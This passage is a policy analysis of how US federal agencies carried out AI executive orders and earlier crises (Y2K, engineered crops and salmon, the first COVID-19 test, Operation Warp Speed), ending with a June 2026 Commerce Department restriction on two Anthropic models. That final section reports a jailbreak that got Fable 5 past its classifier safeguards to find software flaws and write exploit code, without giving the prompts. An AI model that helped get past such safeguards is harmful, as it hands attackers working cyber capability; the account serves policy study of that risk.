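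No outside group could have vetoed these lists, and agencies could publish them without notice and comment. Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, along with vague instructions. They cite Bolton, Potter and Thrower, who analyzed 22,000 regulations and found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads slowed presidents' priority rules. A shortage of expertise seems the weakest of these explanations for the missing lists, since an agency doesn't need many engineers to ask its offices what software they use. Expertise matters more for the plans, which required officials to understand how old statutes might apply to AI.

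Agencies had no clear statement of who had to publish what, which is the kind of coordination failure GAO looks for. The Stanford researchers asked which agencies had to write plans and got no answer. In December 2023 GAO reported that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them it had designated. Of the 23 agencies GAO reviewed, ten had met all their AI requirements, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt. GAO can ask agencies for unpublished records, so its findings suggest that the failures the Stanford researchers saw were not just failures to publicize finished work.

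### Executive Order 14110

Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was much larger. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies responsible for at least one. The White House and its offices had 25 tasks and the Commerce Department had 24. About 72 percent of the requirements had deadlines, nearly all within a year. Twenty-one were about hiring people who understood AI, whom agencies needed to carry out many of the other requirements.

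A year later the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due so far, more than a hundred, on schedule. Stanford's researchers kept a public tracker and looked for evidence beyond the White House's statements. At 90 days, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) could confirm that agencies had finished 11 of the 21 tasks due. It found that eight more were under way and found no independent evidence for the last two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of 69, or 71 percent.

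The researchers last updated the tracker in June 2024, so it can't be used to check the White House's claims about later deadlines. GAO separately checked 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had met them all, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *GAO*.

The work had visible results. The National Science Foundation, with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, opened a pilot programme that gave researchers access to computing power and data. The government's personnel office gave agencies a faster way to hire AI specialists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published draft guidance on the risks of generative AI and on writing secure software for it. The department also set up an institute to test AI models for safety.

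Completing a task did not always create a lasting requirement. The order told Commerce to propose a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Commerce published the proposal on time and the White House counted the task as done, but a proposed rule is not binding. AI developers also had to report their safety tests to Commerce. The White House counted this requirement as done, but Stanford HAI marked it as still in progress because Commerce hadn't disclosed which companies had to report. Commerce never finished the rule that would have required these reports regularly.

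Counting tasks also gives a pilot scheme for renewing visas the same weight as an assessment of how AI could help an attacker damage the power grid. Agencies could complete both without reducing the danger. Measuring whether risks fell would require other evidence, such as how many dangerous capabilities testers found before release and what companies did about them.

Public trackers can make agencies look worse than they are. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish agencies' assessments of the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that publishing them might have helped attackers. But its researchers also could not find details of a Transportation Department working group, where disclosure posed no such risk.

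### Why agencies did more under Order 14110

The confirmed completion rate rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2024, but the two figures are not fully comparable. Lawrence and colleagues could not confirm whether agencies had finished some tasks, so the true rate in 2022 was between 27 and about 84 percent. The true rate for Order 14110 at 180 days was between 71 and 100 percent. These ranges overlap, and better publicity about finished tasks could explain some of the improvement. The 2024 figure also covers only tasks with early deadlines, while the 2022 figure includes vague duties with no deadline.

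GAO's findings suggest that most of the improvement was real, although the agency examined different requirements each time. Several things changed between the two records, and the available evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

The White House put pressure on agencies by publishing progress reports at 90, 150, 180 and 270 days and again after a year, so officials knew that somebody senior would ask about each task. Congress had also held hearings in 2023 after the earlier Stanford findings, and Stanford HAI thinks this outside scrutiny helped. In the meantime, ChatGPT had made AI a prominent political subject.

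Order 14110 also gave clearer instructions, naming the official responsible for most tasks and usually setting a date. Stanford HAI had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out the dated tasks in the earlier orders than the undated ones. But by late 2022 agencies had met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act. Congress set those deadlines, as it did for CISA's late rule on cyber incidents. An agency head can be fired for ignoring the White House but seldom faces a penalty as serious for missing a deadline set by law.

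The change of president in 2021 probably made the earlier record worse. Trump signed Order 13960 seven weeks before he left office, and the AI in Government Act became law less than four weeks before he left, so Biden's officials inherited most of the work during a pandemic. By contrast, the people who wrote Order 14110 also carried it out. The change of president explains only part of the difference, because the budget office's late guidance came under Order 13859, which Trump's own officials had almost two years to carry out.

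Funding is the hardest factor to judge. Executive Order 14110 told the Energy Department to build its AI testing tools only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. The order made hiring easier, but 90 days after it was issued, Stanford HAI could not tell how many people agencies had hired.

The tasks may also have been easier. Stanford's researchers noted that agencies might have started many of them before Biden signed Order 14110. Most called for a report, a plan, guidance or a new committee, and most had a single lead agency that only had to consult the others. The record therefore shows that agencies can work fast when their superiors insist and the law leaves them free to act, which weakens the claim that the federal government can no longer execute at all. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that several agencies must decide jointly, or about binding rules, where the order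 had its clearest failure.

### What outlasted the order

Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (October 2024) predicted that agencies would have carried out most of the order before any new president could repeal it. Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who ran an AI policy group, said it wouldn't make sense for the next president to start from scratch. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and then told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The budget office's memorandum on how agencies should use AI is no longer in force either.

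Several products survived anyway. Commerce kept its testing institute and renamed it. The budget office's replacement memorandum, issued in April 2025, kept the chief AI officers that agencies had appointed under Biden. Agencies still have to list their uses of AI because a 2022 law requires it. Completing a task did little to protect it, and the products that lasted had either a statute behind them or the approval of the new administration.

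In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that the government still needed a better understanding of private technology, including AI, that affects cybersecurity. In 2026 GAO asked a panel of experts to identify the privacy risks of AI and found that the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance for agencies did not fully address them. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by updating the guidance or helping agencies share information. OMB didn't comment.

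GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and recommends that agencies collect the lessons of what they have bought so far. The lists of AI uses that agencies publish are one of the few ways outsiders can follow this growth. In another 2026 review, GAO found that the Small Business Administration hadn't been publishing its lists as the law requires. Officials there couldn't work out why, because the agency had kept too few records and staff who had been responsible for the lists had left.

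## Histories of three earlier federal responses

Audits count finished tasks but seldom follow one problem from the first warning to the end. Historians and auditors have done that for the Year 2000 computer bug, for genetically engineered plants and animals, and for the first year of COVID-19. The three cases can be compared by who could block a response, which procedures applied, who coordinated the agencies, what officials waived, and how the response ended.

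### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew what that would do to benefit payments, air traffic control or weapons. A federal working group first met in late 1995. A House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996 and soon began giving agencies report cards. GAO put the problem on its High-Risk List in February 1997. That May, agencies reported that 21 percent of their most important systems were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

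By February 1998 the share had reached 35 percent. At that pace, agencies would have finished around the summer of 2001. More than 3,500 critical systems still needed repairs and over 1,100 needed replacing. Gene Dodaro, then a senior GAO official, told Congress that agencies would clearly not fix them all in time. He also warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Dodaro, 1998) that agencies had reported the figures themselves and that nobody was checking them consistently.

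President Clinton's *Executive Order 13073*, signed on February 4, 1998, put one person in charge of the federal response to the Year 2000 computer problem. That person reported to the president and chaired a council with a member from every department. Each member had to have enough authority to commit their agency's resources. Under the order, agency heads had to make the problem their highest priority, but the chair had no budget and no power to overrule them.

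The chair was John Koskinen, a former White House budget official who had managed the government shutdowns of 1995. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalled asking agencies to send people who could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time for them to check with headquarters. The independent regulators, which usually keep their distance from the White House, all agreed to join. He set up working groups for 25 parts of the economy, each led by the agency that knew that part best.

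The White House budget office sorted agencies into three tiers and made the two weaker tiers report every month. Koskinen sat in on the monthly meetings of departments that were behind. The Federal Aviation Administration was among the furthest behind. In January 1998 GAO found that the FAA had no central programme for the Year 2000 bug, no complete list of critical systems and no schedule. The FAA then set up an office to run the work, and by September 1999 GAO considered its progress excellent. Since nobody outside the agency had to approve the repairs, the slow start looks like a failure of management.

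Lawyers for private companies warned that exchanging information about faults with competitors might break antitrust law, and that customers might sue if the information proved wrong. Koskinen wanted a law to limit those risks but thought there was no time for hearings and floor debate. The bill therefore had to pass both chambers by unanimous consent, and one objection could have forced it through that slower process. Trial lawyers opposed it, but no member objected. Clinton signed the bill on October 19, 1998, 81 days after it was introduced.

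The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) made it much harder to sue over a false statement about readiness for the Year 2000 computer bug. The person suing had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about the truth. The act also exempted work on the bug from antitrust law until July 2001, except for price-fixing and boycotts. If a company voluntarily answered an agency's questions, the agency could not pass the answers on or use them in a civil lawsuit. The Justice Department had already said that sharing such information did not by itself raise an antitrust problem, so the exemption served partly to reassure companies.

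Every member of Congress had something close to a veto over this bill, yet it became law in under three months. This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, in which veto players can still pass a law when they want the same thing.

Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money that October. The budget office had to approve each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. Agencies got no extra freedom to move their ordinary funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. The Treasury later said it could not have fixed some critical systems without the emergency money. The government's personnel office let agencies pay programmers extra to stay and rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay.

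Agencies reported that 92 percent of their critical systems were ready for the year 2000 by March 31, 1999, the government's deadline. Eleven of the 24 main agencies missed the deadline, most of them narrowly. Some reports were wrong. According to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Dodaro, 1999), the health department had listed as ready 54 systems that contractors ran for Medicare, but an independent reviewer found problems so serious that none of them was ready. By December, agencies reported that 99.9 percent of critical systems were ready.

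Agencies moved almost three times as fast after the council was created as in the nine months before. Koskinen doesn't deserve all the credit, because large software projects tend to finish together near the deadline, and many had begun before he arrived. But GAO's reviewers and the agencies that wrote up their own lessons repeatedly named central leadership as a reason for the success.

Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon couldn't process data from one satellite intelligence system, which returned to full service on January 3. Wind-shear detectors at eight sites failed for about two hours. Some Medicare providers who hadn't updated their software sent in bills dated 1900 or 2099.

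### Was the money wasted?

The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The federal government spent $8.5 billion of that, compared with an early estimate of $2.3 billion. The committee judged the spending necessary because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made the risk of doing less look too great. It also acknowledged that faults in chips inside machinery were far rarer than experts had forecast. Tests late in 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, compared with earlier forecasts of 2 to 3 percent.

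In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He points to places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and concentrated on critical systems, and the country had no serious trouble. Many small American firms did nothing and had few problems. He argues that, for most systems, organizations should have waited and repaired whatever broke.

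The committee's answer to some of this was that countries that started late could copy the leaders' methods, that they did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, and that many temporarily set their clocks back. Quiggin replies that if copying was so easy, Australia should have done the same. Neither side has an estimate of what would have happened to large systems without repairs.

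Faults that appeared early support both positions. A Defense Department supply system miscalculated a date and wrongly deactivated 90,000 inventory items, which could have seriously hampered deliveries. Staff fixed the error in 400 hours of work, about ten weeks for one person. The department's command system, which shows commanders the battlefield, failed a test when testers set the date to 2000. Few people would have wanted to wait for that system to fail in use before repairing it, and Quiggin also makes an exception for the few systems that must run continuously. His argument against the spending is strong for small firms but much weaker for the government's critical systems.

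Quiggin's explanation for the overspending also bears on the argument about procedure. A manager who advised waiting would gain little if the advice was right and would take the blame if anything failed, while nobody could blame a manager who fixed everything. Pahlka found the same incentive behind excessive security checks. In 1998 fear of blame pushed officials towards action, so it doesn't always slow government down. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date change, Quiggin observed that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

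Whether or not the spending was worthwhile, the government did what it set out to do. The budget office wasn't sure the same approach would suit open-ended problems such as computer security. It also opposed GAO's suggestion that a permanent federal technology chief carry on Koskinen's role. Koskinen's council closed in 2000.

### Genetically engineered plants and animals

Genetic engineering required the government to decide what other people could grow and sell, whereas agencies fixing the Year 2000 bug were mostly repairing their own machines. In the mid-1980s the Reagan White House concluded that existing laws were sufficient. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, divided products among agencies mainly by use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered food and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and some microbes, and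 the Agriculture Department plants that might act as pests. A corn plant that makes its own insecticide falls under all three agencies.

This approach spared the White House a fight in Congress, and it served the main crops well enough. Farmers were planting engineered corn, cotton and soybeans by the mid-1990s, and these varieties now cover more than 90 percent of the American land planted with each crop. The approach fitted other products badly. The Agriculture Department's power rested on laws against plant pests, and it could usually apply them to engineered crops because developers used a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry new genes into plants. The lawn-care company Scotts made a herbicide-tolerant grass without using any plant pest, and in 2011 the department said its rules didn't cover the grass.

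Engineered animals were an even worse fit. The company that became AquaBounty had added a growth gene from another species to Atlantic salmon, so the fish reached market size in about half the usual time. The company first approached the FDA in 1995.

| Date | What happened to the AquAdvantage salmon |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The company opens its case with the FDA |
| January 2009 | FDA guidance treats an animal's altered DNA as a new animal drug |
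| September 2010 | FDA staff conclude that the fish is safe to eat, and an advisory committee discusses it |
| December 2012 | The FDA releases a draft environmental assessment dated the previous May |
| November 2015 | The FDA approves the fish |
| December 2015 | Congress blocks imports until the FDA publishes labelling guidelines |
| March 2019 | The FDA lifts the import ban |
| November 2020 | A federal judge orders the FDA to redo part of its environmental review |
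| 2021 | The first sales in the United States |

The process was slow for several reasons. For almost 14 years the FDA had no published policy on the legal status of engineered animals. The company spent part of that time gathering data, so not all of it was delay, but the FDA could have published its guidance sooner without anyone's consent. The formal review then took most of another seven years, much of it spent on the environmental study. The FDA held a finished draft for seven months, though no court or company forced it to.

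The import ban came from a veto point. Lisa Murkowski, a senator from Alaska, where wild salmon is a major industry, pushed to include it in a spending bill. Because AquaBounty hatched its eggs in Canada, the ban kept its fish out of the United States for more than three years after the FDA approved it, although Canadian shoppers were eating it by 2017.

In 2020 the judge found that, even after 25 years, the FDA hadn't properly considered what might happen if the salmon escaped and bred in the wild, which was the main environmental risk. He left the approval in place while the agency redid the analysis. The company stopped farming fish at the end of 2024, when it was short of money and many supermarkets refused to sell its product.

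### The Agriculture Department in court

Courts affected the Agriculture Department's decisions more directly. In 2005 the department allowed farmers to grow herbicide-tolerant alfalfa without restriction, after a short environmental assessment. Conventional seed growers and environmental groups sued, because the new alfalfa could cross with other varieties. In 2007 a federal judge held that the department should have written a full environmental impact statement, and he stopped most new planting. The Supreme Court ruled in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) that the judge's nationwide ban went too far. The department finished its statement, of more than 2,000 pages, in December 2010, and a month later it again allowed unrestricted planting.

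Here procedure clearly caused the delay, since the department had the staff and the will to act and the additional study did not change its mind. A defender of the procedure could answer that the growers had a real interest and that the department had skipped a duty Congress had imposed. If the department had written the full statement in 2005, farmers would probably have lost less time. Engineered sugar beet went through a similar dispute, and the department didn't fully restore its approval until 2012.

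The department also tried to modernize its rules, which dated from 1987. It proposed a new version in 2008 and withdrew it in 2015. It proposed another in January 2017 and withdrew it that November. A third attempt, in 2019, produced a final rule in May 2020 that exempted some plants that breeders could have produced by conventional means. In December 2024 a federal judge in California threw out the rule because the department hadn't adequately explained its choices, and the older rules came back into force 16 years after the first proposal. The court ended only the third attempt, since the department had withdrawn the first two proposals itself.

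Nobody had the authority to settle disagreements among the three agencies. The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017, and presidents signed orders asking for simpler rules in 2019 and 2022. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health and agriculture departments agreed to move oversight of engineered farm animals from the FDA, which is part of the health department, to the Agriculture Department. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, publicly refused to support the agreement, and the next administration didn't carry it out. The framework had been easy to create because it needed no new statute, but without one each agency kept its own legal authority and could refuse to yield to the others.

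### The first COVID-19 test

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on January 20, 2020, and was already working on a test. Before anyone could use it outside the CDC's own laboratories, the FDA had to grant an emergency use authorization, a faster form of approval that requires evidence only that a product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks. The health secretary allowed such authorizations on February 4, and the FDA authorized the CDC's test the same day. The CDC sent kits to state and local public health laboratories, and within days some of them found they couldn't get the test to work.

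The fault arose inside the CDC. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes how three of the agency's laboratories shared the work. One designed the test and checked its quality, another made the chemical ingredients, and a third labelled and packed the kits. The lead laboratory had no written procedures for developing a test kit, and the CDC had no established way to give it more staff or space. As the emergency response grew, it became unclear who was overseeing the kits. The agency also had no common system for controlling laboratory documents or quality.

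On the CDC's side, the problem was too little procedure and too little capacity. BuzzFeed News described the lead laboratory as small, underfunded and overburdened. The trade newsletter G2 Intelligence, summarizing a National Public Radio investigation, reported that a final check on February 6 showed the kits could fail a third of the time, and that the CDC sent them out anyway. If so, the agency did have a step that caught the problem, but people under pressure overrode it.

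The FDA's rules made the effects of the fault in the CDC's test much worse. Hospital and university laboratories often design tests for their own patients, and the FDA did not ordinarily require them to get its approval first. Once the secretary had declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to get an authorization. An emergency power that Congress meant to speed up new products therefore added a step for laboratories that could have started testing. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) concludes that many laboratories could not use the CDC's test for weeks, while no other test had authorization.

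The FDA changed its policy on February 29, 25 days after it had authorized the CDC's test. Qualified laboratories could now use tests they had checked themselves and apply for authorization afterwards. The CDC also had a working kit by then. No statute had changed, so the FDA could have made the same decision at the start of the month, but it assumed that the CDC's test would be enough and was slow to learn how little testing the public laboratories were doing.

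In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without authorization. Poor tests reached the market, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply. The inspector general found that the FDA often accepted weaker evidence to get tests out sooner, and that skipping its review let bad products through. Applications also overwhelmed the agency, which had decided to accept all of them and had no plan for such a workload. Many were poor and came from companies that had never dealt with the FDA. It still authorized more than 100 tests by the end of May.

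A standing task force linked the FDA, the CDC and the agency that oversees clinical laboratories. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics*, it helped laboratories put authorized tests to use, but its job began only once a test had authorization. Nobody was responsible for making sure the country had enough tests, and the inspector general called for a national testing strategy. All three agencies belong to the same department, so this failure counts against the view that merging agencies cures poor coordination.

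### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the same administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to get a vaccine to Americans by January 2021. The health and defence departments jointly ran it. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, chose the candidates, and Gustave Perna, an army general who specialized in supply, handled production and delivery. Congress had already provided almost $10 billion, and the total later grew.

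Vaccine development is slow partly because its stages run one after another. Companies usually wait to build factories until trials have shown that a vaccine works, because they could lose the investment if it fails. Operation Warp Speed paid for production during the trials and backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so that the program could succeed even if some failed. Many of its deals used other transaction agreements, flexible contracts that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The Department of Health and Human Services had also used a 2005 emergency law to shield manufacturers from most lawsuits over injuries.

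Officials still required large trials, which enrolled about 30,000 volunteers for Moderna's vaccine and about 44,000 for Pfizer's. In October the FDA told companies it wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, which ruled out an authorization before the November election. Pfizer applied on November 20, an outside panel reviewed the data in public, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. It authorized Moderna's a week later, seven months after the programme began, whereas vaccines have commonly taken about ten years.

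Warp Speed built on earlier work. Government scientists had spent years studying related viruses, and Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March, two months before the programme existed. Pfizer took no federal money for development, though it had an advance order worth $1.95 billion. The programme contributed most clearly to production, because doses were ready to ship as soon as the FDA authorised them.

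Speed had drawbacks here too. The flexible contracts could leave out the usual public protections on patents and prices, and outsiders found them hard to inspect. Emergent BioSolutions, which had a federal contract for work at its Baltimore plant, contaminated and ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine there in early 2021.

Warp Speed also missed its goal of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December. By then, about 2.8 million had received a dose. The earlier stages had gone quickly under a commander with a budget, but officials left the vaccinations to states, hospitals and pharmacies, and Congress didn't provide large sums for that work until December 27.

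### Comparing the cases

| | Year 2000 bug | Biotechnology | First COVID-19 test | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block it | Hardly anyone, for federal repairs | Each agency in its own field, Congress, courts | The FDA | The FDA, after the trials |
| Main procedures | Controls on spending and hiring | Product review, environmental studies, rulemaking | Emergency authorization | Clinical trials, emergency authorization |
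| Who coordinated | Koskinen's council | The White House, without power to settle disputes | Nobody for testing as a whole | Slaoui and Perna |
| What officials waived | Limits on rehiring and pay; Congress relaxed liability and antitrust law | Little, apart from exemptions a court struck down | Review before use, from February 29 | Most purchasing rules; manufacturers' liability |
| How it ended | Few failures, disputed cost | Crops widespread, salmon 26 years to market, rules back to the old version | Weeks with little testing | Two vaccines in seven months, slow delivery |

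The two successes each had a deadline, an accountable lead, plenty of money and broad agreement on the goal, much as GAO's advice on shared tasks would suggest. The deadlines probably worked because missing them would have done harm, which was not true of the dates Congress set for CISA's cyber rule. Nobody could postpone January 1, 2000, and in 2020 each month without a vaccine meant thousands more deaths.

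Agreement on the goal may matter more than it first appears. Nobody wanted federal computers to crash, so the officials Koskinen persuaded already shared his aim. Few people in 2020 wanted the vaccines to fail. But people disagreed about whether an engineered salmon should exist at all. A biotechnology czar could have gotten the FDA's policy published sooner, but couldn't have made Alaska's fishing industry and AquaBounty want the same thing.

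Procedure did the most damage in the alfalfa case, where a study delayed a decision for years without changing it. With the first COVID-19 test, procedure turned a technical fault at the CDC into a 25-day national shortage, but it explains little of the fault itself or of the FDA's long indecision about the salmon. Warp Speed kept the trials, which were the slowest procedure, and saved time by paying for other work to be done during them. This suggests that a government can sometimes save time by spending money instead of cutting steps, but only if it is willing to pay for factories it may not need.

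The cases also weaken the broad version of the coordination claim. Koskinen's council brought together every department, and Warp Speed brought together two that rarely work so closely, while the testing failure happened within a single department. Having a single lead seems to have mattered more than whether the agencies shared a department.

Three cases are too few to establish what caused success. People also remember these cases because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence about ordinary problems that agencies handled quietly or ignored. Both successes had a deadline, a lead, money and agreement, so it is impossible to tell which of these was needed. All four may have followed from a threat that everyone could understand and fear. If so, appointing a czar for a vaguer risk would not reproduce the result.

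The tasks were different too. In the successes the government was mostly repairing its own equipment or buying something, while in the biotechnology and testing cases it was deciding what other people could do, and courts protect those people's rights. The best comparison is between the test and the vaccine, which had the same president, health department and emergency law. But the CDC's laboratory was working on the test in January 2020, before most officials had grasped the danger, while Slaoui and Perna began leading the vaccine program in May with billions of dollars and the country's attention.

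Adding cases would help only if researchers chose them without regard to how they ended. HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, had a fixed launch date, ample money and a president who cared about it, but it failed on its opening day in October 2013. Its lack of a clear project lead fits the pattern. However, the Obama administration was also trying to build something new and complicated on a short schedule, with contractors it struggled to supervise, and any of those difficulties could have been enough to cause the failure.

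## A documented case of unilateral action: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Almost everyone shared officials' goals in responding to the Year 2000 bug and the pandemic, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models from Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, against the company's wishes. The department imposed the restrictions three days after the models' release and lifted them 18 days later. Congress passed no law, no agency wrote a rule and no judge ruled on the matter. Reporters obtained the letters and Anthropic published its own account, so outsiders can follow the episode almost day by day.

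### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the best human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. The government had helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

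At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

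Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the letter.

### What each side said

In the letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed official said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

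*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the fullest account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described what the jailbreak made possible as a working cyber weapon.

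These reasons are compatible, because a jailbreak could give a foreign spy the abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold. But they call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair a safeguard within weeks but could do nothing about the state of the government's computers.

Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentioned an earlier request to withdraw the model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set by statute.

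Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code.

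Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, had found even the original safeguards extremely strong.

If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained that the government still hadn't officially explained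 what triggered the restrictions or why it had lifted them.

The two sides also had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, using four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, since other public models could do the same things. An official who thought Fable 5 could do much more than they could with the same prompts would score it higher, and only further testing could resolve that disagreement.

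### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was still fighting that designation in court when the letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the export restrictions as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

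Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce could end the speculation by publicly stating what the threat is, what steps would remove it and how likely other models are to face the same treatment.

Other facts count against the idea that officials simply wanted to punish the company. They had worked with Anthropic on testing for weeks, they lifted the restrictions in under three weeks, and they asked its main competitor to hold back a model in the same month. Officials may also have had mixed motives, and the documents can't show how much the quarrel influenced each of them. Even if they acted in good faith, a private letter to one company doesn't offer the reassurance of a general rule, for which an agency has to publish criteria that apply to every company.

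### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter saying that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed organizations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Anthropic said these organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered the organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

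Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI tested it. The company admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 restrictions, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

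In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set out no criteria for restoring it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

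Anthropic described its side of the bargain more fully. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Much of this extended existing work, since Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, but it was now making these promises to a department that could switch its products off.

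### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Administration Regulations, which specify the exports that need a licence.

The act's *Administrative procedure* section, in the U.S. Code, exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for rulemaking and its provisions on court review. A manufacturer could use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an ordinary rule on DNA printers as arbitrary, but to challenge an export control it would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called an earlier exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but Congress wrote the exemption into the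 new act.

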